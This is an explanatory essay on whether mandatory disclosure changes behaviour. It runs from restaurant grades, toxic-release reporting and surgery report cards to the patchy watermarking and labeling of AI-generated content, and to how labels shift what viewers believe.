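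In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county's inspectors began giving restaurants letter-grade cards for their windows, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but diners hadn't seen the results. By the end of 1998, about 80% of the restaurants in one large sample were in cities that required them to display the card.

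*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) is the best-known study of the introduction of restaurant grade cards. Inspection scores rose by 5.3% where restaurants had to display the card and by 3.9% where display was optional. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

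The rise in scores is weak evidence by itself. Every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, so there was no ungraded group in Los Angeles to compare with. The county also changed its scoring twice, and the first change alone raised scores by about eight points. Jin and Leslie adjusted for both changes, but inspectors may have become more generous once a B cost the owner money. The hospital data mattered so much because generous scoring can't prevent food poisoning.

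Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the study's illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. While planning a randomized trial of grades around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fluctuate so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They went back to the Los Angeles data to see why the effect had been so clear there.

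Ho and colleagues reproduced the original result, but it didn't hold up when they looked at a longer period. Jin and Leslie's hospital data started in 1995. Ho and colleagues collected admissions back to 1983 and reported salmonella cases back to 1964, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before 1995. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles began grading restaurants, and they fell in neighboring counties too. In 1998, reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

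Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, but the estimated effect was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie compared foodborne illness in Los Angeles with the rest of California, and used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second check because dirty kitchens don't cause them. The model had separate trends for foodborne and other digestive illnesses in Los Angeles but a single trend for both in the rest of the state, although the two moved in opposite directions in both places. The table shows how much this matters when the rest of Southern California is the comparison group. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions after the grades began, which are close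 to percentage changes when small.

| Model | Foodborne, Los Angeles | Foodborne, rest of Southern California | Other digestive, Los Angeles | Other digestive, rest of Southern California | Effect credited to grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.09 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Corrected | −0.19 | −0.19 | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.02 |

The last column is the gap between the two places in foodborne illness minus their gap in other digestive illness, with small differences from rounding. The grades appear to cut admissions by about a quarter in the original model but have no detectable effect in the corrected one.

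The correction is slightly less decisive when the comparison group is all of California outside Los Angeles. With the original list of illnesses and the original years, the corrected model still shows a drop of roughly 14% to 18%. The drop disappears once Ho and colleagues add campylobacter, one of the two most common bacterial causes of food poisoning, which the original study left out.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They agreed that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have affected neighboring counties too. Such spillovers could occur in a chain with kitchens in several counties, but they can't explain a decline that began years before the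 grades. Ho and colleagues also found no statistical sign of spillovers, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. The critics responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two more years of earlier data removes the effect.

The critics have the stronger argument, but it concerns only illness. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue or scores. Diners probably did reward an A, which gave owners a reason to want one, but nobody has shown that fewer people got sick as a result.

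### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory, the register that let researchers follow polluting plants after their sale, is probably the most cited example of disclosure that changes what firms do. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires American plants above a certain size to report how much of each listed chemical they release each year, but it doesn't limit the releases.

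By the late 1990s, plants were reporting releases of the original chemicals nearly half as large as in 1988. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies lost an average of about $4 million in share value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell the most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. The comparison with industry peers is useful, but something else, such as a lawsuit over the same pollution, could have caused both the fall in share price and the cut in reported emissions.

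The main dispute is over whether the cuts were real. Plants report their own releases, often from engineering estimates, and the government seldom measures what leaves the site. In a 2006 paper, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, reported releases fell much more than the levels measured in the air. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against the pattern that real measurements tend to follow, in which 1 is the most common first digit. Reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the pattern.

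Plants can also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount of it. If a plant uses 26,000 pounds and the threshold is 25,000, cutting use by 5% removes all of its releases of that chemical from the reported total. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts during the 1990s.

The register as a whole has no good comparison group, because no similar records exist from before it. Pollution probably fell, since air monitors showed drops for some chemicals and other environmental laws were getting stricter. How much of the drop came from disclosure is unknown.

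### Water bills and carbon figures

Later studies had better data on the period before the rule they examined. In 1996, Congress required American water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on the contaminants in their water and any violations of safety limits. Suppliers serving more than 10,000 people had to mail the report to every customer. Smaller suppliers could use cheaper methods, such as a newspaper notice.

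Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference in a 2008 study of 517 water systems in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They compared violations at systems that had to mail the report with violations at smaller ones, before and after the rule. Having to mail the report cut total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can't switch water suppliers, so lost customers can't explain the drop. Managers or local officials may have wanted to avoid angry calls.

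One weakness is that large suppliers differ from small ones in ways that could also have changed in the late 1990s. Another is that a violation depends partly on how many samples the supplier takes. At larger systems, a violation for coliform bacteria occurred when more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. Three positives in 50 samples is 6%, but if the supplier takes 15 more samples and all are clean, the share falls to 4.6%, which is not a violation. Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead found evidence in 2009 that some Massachusetts systems took extra samples to avoid violations. The drop in violations may therefore overstate how much cleaner the water became.

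Carbon reporting has produced smaller but fairly consistent effects. From late 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on a main stock exchange had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and colleagues estimated in 2021 that these companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, and that their profit margins did not change significantly.

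They could measure this because the European carbon market already required large plants to report emissions, which independent verifiers checked. Those figures were in a public register, so an investor could have added up the emissions from a company's plants, but few would have bothered. The new rule gave shareholders and the board a single total, which seems to have mattered even though the underlying figures were already public. The main doubt is that Britain also put a minimum price on carbon from power stations in 2013, so an estimate that includes power stations would partly reflect that price.

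In the United States, large industrial plants have had to report greenhouse gas emissions since 2010, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures in 2012. Sorabh Tomar found in 2023 that plants reduced emissions by 7.9% after publication. He attributes much of the drop to benchmarking, as managers saw for the first time how their plants compared with competitors' and realized they could do better. Worry about future climate laws also seems to have played a part. Many plants hadn't measured their emissions until the program required it, so there is little data from before publication, and it is difficult to rule out that emissions were already falling.

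If Tomar is right about benchmarking, the firms that file disclosures can be their most useful readers. Even if the public never opens the database, an engineer who finds that a rival makes the same cement with 15% less carbon can show a manager that the reduction is possible.

### Surgeons who avoided risky patients

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Both adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so that surgeons wouldn't look bad for taking hard cases. In New York, the adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, and supporters credited the reports.

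The adjustment can't capture everything a surgeon notices, which gives surgeons a reason to turn patients away. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% chance of dying and 20 frail patients who each have a 10% chance. On average, 2.8 of them will die. If the state's formula misses some of the frailty and puts the risk for the 20 at 5.5%, it predicts only 1.9 deaths, so the surgeon looks 47% worse than expected. If the surgeon refuses the 20 frail patients, they lose their operation, and the surgeon looks average without having become any better at operating, because the actual and predicted averages are both 0.8 deaths.

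In 2003, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues tested whether public reports on bypass surgery led surgeons to choose healthier patients. They compared elderly Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons couldn't choose who was in that group. After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before surgery, a rough measure of how sick they were, fell by about 4% to 5%, with no matching change among heart attack patients.

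More patients got bypass surgery, but the extra operations went mostly to healthier people, who needed them less. Sicker heart attack patients had worse outcomes, and costs rose. One benefit was that more of the severely ill patients who had surgery went to teaching hospitals, which are better at difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. Their data stop in 1994, soon after Pennsylvania's reports began, and cover only the elderly, so later reports with better risk adjustment may have done less harm.

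Surgeons also had some control over the risk adjustment. After New York's reports began, hospitals recorded chronic lung disease and other risk factors in many more patients. Some of the increase probably came from more careful record-keeping, but each extra diagnosis raised the number of deaths the formula predicted and made the surgeon look better.

### What the successful rules share

The rules that most plausibly changed firms for the better had four things in common. The disclosed figure measured something close to what readers cared about, someone other than the firm could check it, readers could compare firms on one scale, and at least one reader could impose consequences for a bad figure. That reader was sometimes a customer, but for water disclosures it was more likely a local official, and for carbon disclosures a manager or a shareholder.

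Surgery reports had all four features, so these features aren't sufficient. The problem was that surgeons could choose which patients counted toward their score. Los Angeles inspectors decided when to visit, and a restaurant couldn't keep its dirty kitchen out of the inspection. Similarly, a cereal maker can't leave some of the sugar out of the total. The sesame rule had a narrower problem, since it penalized only undeclared sesame.

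No study has changed these features one at a time, and researchers tend to study rules that attract attention, so the table is a summary of a few cases rather than a tested theory.

| Rule | Is the figure close to the harm? | Who checks it? | Can readers compare? | Who can make a bad figure costly? | Can the firm choose what counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's warning labels | Fairly; sugar and calories, but not sweeteners | Anyone with a laboratory can test the food | Yes, within some categories | Shoppers | Only by stopping just below the limit |
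| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Fairly; kitchen hygiene, not illness | County inspectors | Yes, by letter | Diners | No, though inspectors may be lenient |
| Drinking-water reports | Yes, contaminants in the water | State regulators, using the supplier's samples | Yes, against legal limits | Local officials, angry customers | Partly, by taking extra samples |
| Carbon reports | Yes, tonnes emitted | Independent verifiers in Europe; a federal agency in the US | Yes, in tonnes | Managers, investors, future lawmakers | Little, while the firm keeps the plant |
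| Toxics Release Inventory | Partly; pounds, not toxicity | Mostly nobody | Yes, but pounds of different chemicals aren't equivalent | Investors, neighbors, journalists | Yes, by falling below a threshold or changing an estimate |
| Heart surgery reports | Yes, deaths | State health agencies | Yes, after risk adjustment | Patients, referring doctors, hospitals | Yes, by turning patients away |
| Sesame labeling | Yes, presence of the allergen | The FDA, through recalls | Yes, present or absent | Few shoppers, since the allergy is rare | Yes, by adding sesame and declaring it |

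## Who labels AI-generated content and who does not

An AI label depends on several parties. Suppose a small news page makes a picture of a flooded street with an AI tool and posts it on Instagram. Instagram can label the picture automatically only if the tool wrote a mark into the file, the mark survived until the upload, and Instagram checks for that kind of mark. Otherwise, viewers see a label only if the page adds one.

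The losses add up quickly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 of 100 AI pictures come from generators that add a mark, and 56 still have it when they reach the platform. If the platform detects half of those marks, it labels 28 pictures. If uploaders disclose 30% of the rest, about half of the 100 pictures carry a label. Detecting every surviving mark would raise that total only to about 69, because 44 pictures arrive without one.

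These are averages over everyone who posts. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark and leave the picture unlabeled, so the averages overstate the chance of a label on deceptive pictures, which matter most.

### Generators that add no mark

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators from the top results on Google Search and in Apple's App Store, and from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. With each system they made at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one openly described as a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They looked for marks in the files and for any mention of marking in the documentation and code. They found marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%.

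| Kind of system | Tested | Added a mark to at least some pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini | 10 | 8 |
| An app that reaches another company's model over the internet, such as Canva | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| An app that sells a model under its own brand without naming it | 15 | 3 |

Large companies with their own models mostly add marks, but the marks are often missing from apps that other developers build on those models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use an open-source watermark in some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find it in many of the apps built on them. Article 50 makes the app's provider responsible for marking, rather than the company that trained the model, and that provider may be a tiny firm with no expertise in watermarking.

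The marks were also fragile. Eleven of the 19 systems relied on metadata without putting a watermark in the picture itself, and five marked only some of their pictures. Nine of the 50 put a visible notice on the picture, but five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

This study counts each generator once, whether it is ChatGPT or an obscure phone app, so the share of all AI pictures with a mark was probably well above 38%. The tests also took place before the legal duties began, so a missing mark broke no rule. As of June 2026, *AI Watermarking* (2026) still described marking by companies' publicly available models as "limited but growing", and most common for images. Text is marked less often. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that Google began watermarking text in 2024, while OpenAI built a text watermark and withheld it.

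### Marks that disappear or that nobody reads

Social media platforms often strip the metadata stored alongside a picture in its file, to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. A picture saved from one platform and posted on another may therefore have no record of its origin, even though nobody meant to hide it. A watermark inside the picture lasts longer, but EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union site, warns that heavy compression or editing can make one hard to detect. People can also remove marks on purpose.

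The best evidence on platforms comes from two audits by Indicator. For the first, published in October 2025, Indicator spent three weeks sharing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they labeled only 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest labeled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labeled only videos made with its own in-app generator, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

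For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

Most of these failures occur because generators write their marks in different formats, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Meta's generator writes a plain metadata field. OpenAI's and Google's use different versions of C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata. LinkedIn reads C2PA but not the plain field, so it caught everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest reads both formats but couldn't interpret Google's version of C2PA, so it caught only OpenAI and Meta. Both platforms could read the marks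 from two of the three generators, which would explain why each scored 67%. Instagram seems to read only the plain field, and it caught only some of the pictures from Meta's own generator.

Indicator's test was about as easy as a test of labeling can be, because three of the largest AI companies made the tools and every platform had promised to label the tools' output. Yet about six in seven of Indicator's AI pictures had no label on Instagram in March 2026, so a missing label there was almost no evidence that a picture was real.

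These figures may be out of date because both audits took place before Article 50 applied and before Meta began limiting the reach of unlabeled AI content in December 2026. Large platforms in California must start showing hidden marks in 2027, and they could fix much of the problem by reading each other's formats.

A viewer who doubts a picture can also try the detection tools that some AI companies offer for their own generators. In August 2026, Indicator, working with the human rights organization WITNESS, found such tools at six of thirteen large providers and tested them. Only one recognized all the test pictures from its own company's generator.

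The detection tools also remain separate. OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID watermark, which could make a shared tool possible, but EBU Spotlight reports that OpenAI's detector still works only on OpenAI's output. Even if every tool finds nothing, a picture may have come from a generator that adds no mark.

### The companies that signed the EU code

According to the European Commission, 103 organizations had signed the provider section of the EU's code of practice by 18 November 2026. That section commits them to marking content and offering a detector. Another section, on visible labels, has 219 signatories, and 56 organizations signed both.

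The provider list includes Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia, as well as the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. Some signatories don't run a generator, because the Commission also invites companies that sell marking or detection technology to sign. The total of 103 is therefore a poor measure of how much AI content comes from signatories.

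Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI, Suno, TikTok and xAI are not on the list. Together they cover a good part of the market for AI images, video, voices and music. Seven of the thirteen providers in Indicator's August test had not signed.

A company's absence from the list appears to be only weak evidence that it doesn't mark its output. Of the ten companies that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested with their own models, OpenAI and Google later signed, and both already marked their pictures. Six of the other eight did too, including Adobe, Midjourney and xAI. So 80% of the ten companies marked their pictures, compared with 75% of those that haven't signed. The sample is tiny, and the tests are older than the list.

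Companies can have ordinary reasons not to sign the code. Signatories must accept a whole section and can't pick individual commitments, so a company satisfied with its own marking method may prefer to defend that method to a regulator. But a company that doesn't sign gives up the legal protection that signing brings, so it is reasonable to ask why, though not to conclude much from the decision alone.

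A signature is also weak evidence. Signing takes a form and a senior executive's approval, and the European Commission lets signatories withdraw by letter. A careless company can sign as easily as a careful one, so the signature can't distinguish them unless somebody checks what the company does afterward. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 doesn't require a shared test of the marks, an independent audit, or a detector that the company doesn't control. A signatory could add a weak mark and also run the only tool that would reveal the weakness.

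Signing makes a company easier to check because it commits the company to specific measures that outsiders can look for, such as a free detector. Indicator's August test was a check of this kind. If someone repeated it every few months and published the results by company, readers would learn more than they do from the list of signatories.

### Uploaders who say nothing

When the automatic steps fail, the label depends on the person who posts. In *Agentic AI Accounts* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos, some posting more than ten a day. Over a month in August and September 2025, the accounts posted 43,798 items, and 55% had no AI label. TikTok itself had labeled only 1.38%, so nearly all the labels came from the creators.

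In a sample of TikTok creators, only 10% labeled all their AI content, 29.6% labeled none, and the other 60% labeled some. Some of those who labeled inconsistently probably forgot, but a creator could also label a harmless video of talking cats and leave a fake news report unlabeled, and the totals don't separate the two. The accounts came from TikTok's recommendation feed, so the sample leans towards creators the algorithm was promoting.

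Scientists disclose less than these accounts do. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, which nearly always required declaring its use. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards and found a declaration in 76, or 0.1%. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but they statistically estimated that AI use in that quarter was about 40 times higher, which implies roughly 17%.

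The 40-to-1 ratio may overstate how often authors failed to disclose AI use. The method estimates how much AI writing a large group of papers contains, and it can't separate light polishing from paragraphs that a model wrote. He and Bu looked for declarations in the methods and acknowledgments, but a few journals collect them in a cover letter or a submission form that readers never see. Some of the policies were also new. Even if the true ratio were only 10 to 1, most authors who used AI would have said nothing that a reader could find.

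The policies themselves seem to have made little difference. AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without one. Two thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all journals have one, so this is roughly what we'd expect if authors ignored the policies. (The comparison is rough, because journals publish different numbers of papers.)

Researchers disclose AI use much more often when asked directly. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined two computer science conferences, ICLR, which collects free-text statements on AI use, and EMNLP, which uses a checklist. Disclosures appeared in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR and 40% of EMNLP papers, although neither conference strictly enforces its rule. Computer scientists probably use AI more than most researchers, and these papers are newer than most of He and Bu's,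 but those differences would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 0.43% and 64%. Many researchers who don't disclose AI use in journals are probably not trying to hide it.

More disclosures don't always mean more information. The same disclosure statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. It covered everything a disclosure should cover, but readers can't learn from it what any particular paper's authors did.

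Newspapers are similar to journals. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers through Pangram, an AI text detector. The detector flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-written. The rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged opinion pieces 6.4 times as often as news articles, largely because of guest contributors.

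Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed the use of AI. The researchers found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers. No general American law required disclosure, so most of the newspapers broke neither a law nor a published rule of their own.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, which is a reason to check the detector. The study's best check used 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT existed. Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,000 news articles, but it flagged roughly 17,000. False alarms therefore can't explain the 9%, though Pangram's results can't show whether a reporter used AI to draft an article or to tidy up some of its paragraphs.

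Disclosure looks no better among books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. None of the books with a lot of detected AI text disclosed it, and these books sold well and took top ranks from others.

| Who | What the researchers counted | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos | Posts | 45% |
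| US newspapers | Articles that a detector flagged | 3.5% |
| Leading journals, early 2025 | Papers, against estimated AI use | About 2.5% |
| Self-published novels on Amazon | Books with substantial detected AI text | 0% |

The studies' methods differ too much for exact comparisons, but people who mass-produce AI videos disclose their AI use far more often than professors and journalists do. One reason may be that TikTok gives them a label to switch on. Another is probably that viewers don't care much who wrote a light entertainment video, while a scientist's or columnist's reputation depends on having done the writing.

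### What a label costs

Labeling AI use can cost honest people money. Kickstarter, where the public funds creative projects in advance, began requiring creators to disclose AI use in August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared AI projects with other projects before and after the change. The rule cut the money AI projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%, which implies that the average backer also pledged about a fifth less.

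On these numbers, the compliance condition is hard to meet. If labeling a project costs its creator 40% of the money, and getting caught hiding AI use would cost all of it, disclosure pays only if the platform catches at least 40% of hidden AI projects. The 30% loss assumed in the earlier travel channel example was therefore plausible.

The disclosure rule may not have caused the entire 39.8% drop. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by searching for keywords. Before the rule, this would mostly have found creators who were happy to advertise their use of AI. Afterwards, it would also have found creators who mentioned AI only because they had to, and their projects might have raised less anyway. Public opinion of AI art was also changing in 2023. But Wang and Liang also ran four randomized online experiments, in which they varied the disclosure and asked people whether they would pledge,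 and the results support the idea that people react to what a disclosure contains.

In the experiments, people were less willing to pledge when AI had done more of the work, because they thought the creator was less competent. Detailed and sincere-sounding disclosures reduced this effect, while very upbeat ones made it worse because people suspected the creator of overselling the AI. A creator who can explain that AI only cleaned up the background of a drawing should therefore lose less support than one who can only attach a label reading "AI". Similarly, *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that a bare statement of AI use may lead readers to think less of a scientific paper before they can find out how the authors checked the output.

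Researchers have also measured the downside of labeling for much larger purchases. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, a presentation by Choi, Ghose and colleagues at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, describes an experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car marketplace between November 2024 and August 2025. Users were randomly assigned to seven groups of about 22,000 people each. One group saw no summary of a car's customer reviews. The other six saw a summary with an AI label, a human label or no label, and it gave either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths.

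| What users saw | Requests to consult a dealer | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, "AI-Generated" | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only, "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only, "AI-Generated" | 1,768 | 87 |

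With a balanced summary, the AI label raised consultation requests by 24% and cut purchases by 46%, from 70 to 38, compared with no label. The purchase counts are small, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. At the site's average price of about $62,000, 32 fewer sales come to roughly $2 million. When the summary mentioned only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases.

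Choi and colleagues argue that people took "AI-Generated" to mean that a machine had read all the reviews, which made them believe both the praise and the criticism more, rather than making them distrust the summary. The praise brought people to the dealer, and the criticism discouraged them when they had to pay. If this explanation is right, the marketplace lost sales because people believed accurate criticism. Some of them may have been better off not buying, so a lost sale isn't necessarily a harm from disclosure.

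The human label is the more worrying part of the table because it went with the most purchases for both kinds of summary. A marketplace with a balanced summary written by AI would have sold 97 cars by falsely labeling it as human-written, 70 with no label and 38 by labeling it as AI-written.

Labels don't always put viewers off. Wang and Liang cite research on short-video platforms in which disclosure made viewers more willing to engage when they thought the AI was capable. This may be another reason why so many TikTok creators label their AI content voluntarily.

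### Careless, embarrassed and malicious

People leave off labels for different reasons. Some are careless or don't know that a label is required. He and Bu think many authors are unaware of journals' policies or unsure how much AI use counts. Others may not know that AI was involved. Russell and colleagues describe a *Calexico Chronicle* article that the reporter seems to have written without AI, apart from a quotation that the detector classified as AI-generated. A source had probably sent the reporter the AI-written quotation.

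Others know they should disclose their use of AI but are embarrassed to or can't afford to. A scientist may fear that reviewers will question a paper's originality, and a Kickstarter creator may need the 40% they stand to lose by disclosing. Their work can be good, and a label would make buyers undervalue it.

Malicious actors need people to believe something false. Some of the TikTok accounts in *Agentic AI Accounts* presented invented stories as news reports, and others promoted dubious health supplements. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper called *Argonaut* that consisted entirely of AI-generated articles credited to reporters who apparently didn't exist.

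However, AI-generated content can do harm without anyone intending it. When Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector judged fully AI-generated, 41 contained at least one made-up or incorrect claim, compared with five of 100 human-written ones. Most of the editors who published the flagged articles presumably weren't trying to mislead anyone, so a regulator who pursued only deliberate deception would miss a lot of false information.

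When AI-generated content has no label, readers can't tell whether the person who posted it was careless, embarrassed or malicious, but these three groups respond to different changes. The conference papers suggest that a direct question at submission or upload gets careless people to disclose. A label with room for an explanation, or a promise not to demote labeled work, makes disclosure easier for people who are embarrassed. None of these measures will persuade a malicious uploader to disclose.

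Nobody has measured how large the three groups are. In the TikTok sample, 29.6% of accounts never label anything, but that is a poor estimate of the malicious share because it also includes anyone who has never noticed the setting.

Meta's December 2026 rules let creators recover lost reach by adding a label, which may begin to separate careless, embarrassed and malicious creators. Careless creators have good reason to add the label, and embarrassed ones have little reason left to hide their AI use once Meta has noticed it. Malicious creators can abandon the account. When Stanusch and colleagues tried to track the TikTok accounts they were studying, several changed names or vanished, and some creators opened new accounts with the same kind of videos.

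## What people infer from a label, from no label and from too many labels

Even when a label reaches viewers, they can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who sees "AI-generated" under a picture of a flooded street learns how the picture was made, but probably wanted to know whether the street flooded. Many people seem to treat a picture's origin as evidence of whether the event happened, which helps them with some posts and misleads them with others.

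### Process labels and harm labels

A process label describes how content was made ("made with AI"), while a harm label warns how it could affect viewers ("may mislead"). The EU's "AI" icon is a process label, and Meta's "High Risk AI" label is closer to a harm label. Harm labels take more work because somebody has to judge the content as well as its origin.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. People then rated how much they believed its claim. The first three rows of the table come from the first experiment (3,223 people) and the last two from the second (4,356 people).

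| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Rank of the middle viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 | 44th |
| "False" | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 | 41st |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 | 39th |
| Altered, and could mislead | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 | 39th |
| Made with AI, and could mislead | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 | 37th |

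The last column gives a rough picture of the effect sizes. If 100 people who saw no label lined up from least to most convinced, the middle viewer of the "AI-Generated" label would stand 44th in that line, compared with about 50th for the middle person who saw no label. Every label made people more skeptical, but none made a big difference. Labels that combined a process cue with a harm cue worked best, though their effect was no larger than the two cues' separate effects added together.

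With the plain AI label, people's stated willingness to share the post fell by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither drop is distinguishable from zero. The labels that did not mention AI did reduce willingness to share in the first experiment. People share things because they are funny or outrageous, as well as because they believe them, so a platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake probably needs more than a label saying how it was made.

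Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found less difference between the two kinds of label. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with AI-made or AI-altered pictures and half with press photographs, and asked whether each event had really happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and a "Misleading" label by 0.28. The smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the experiment compared a process label with one that combined both kinds, and it doesn't quite show that wording is irrelevant.

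### Labels on things that are true

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so any fall in belief was an improvement. But plenty of AI content is accurate, and people who believe it less because of a label end up worse informed.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a news article on 3,861 British adults. They were a random sample of the population, so the results are easier to generalize than those from the volunteer panels used in most of this research. The article, laid out like a BBC page, described a proposal for a universal basic income. For half the readers, it ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale. The text was otherwise identical, so the label caused the drop.

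One reason may be that readers assume more automation than there was. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which headlines labeled "AI-generated" lost credibility even when they were accurate, partly because people took the label to mean that no human had been involved.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative design because it separates the origin of a picture from the truth of the claim beside it. The 1,354 participants, from the United States and the EU, each judged 24 posts, six for every combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-made picture. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI picture, and the last saw labeling that was wrong for a third of the posts. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

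| Post | Correct judgments when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made picture | More |
| True claim, AI-made picture | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made picture | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change |

People used the label as a shortcut for "false" and its absence as a shortcut for "true". Labels helped slightly with false posts that had an AI picture, which people correctly rejected 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But across all posts, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average score on a standard measure of that ability fell from 0.47 to 0.41, which is equivalent to dropping from about 59% right to 58% for someone equally inclined to answer true or false.

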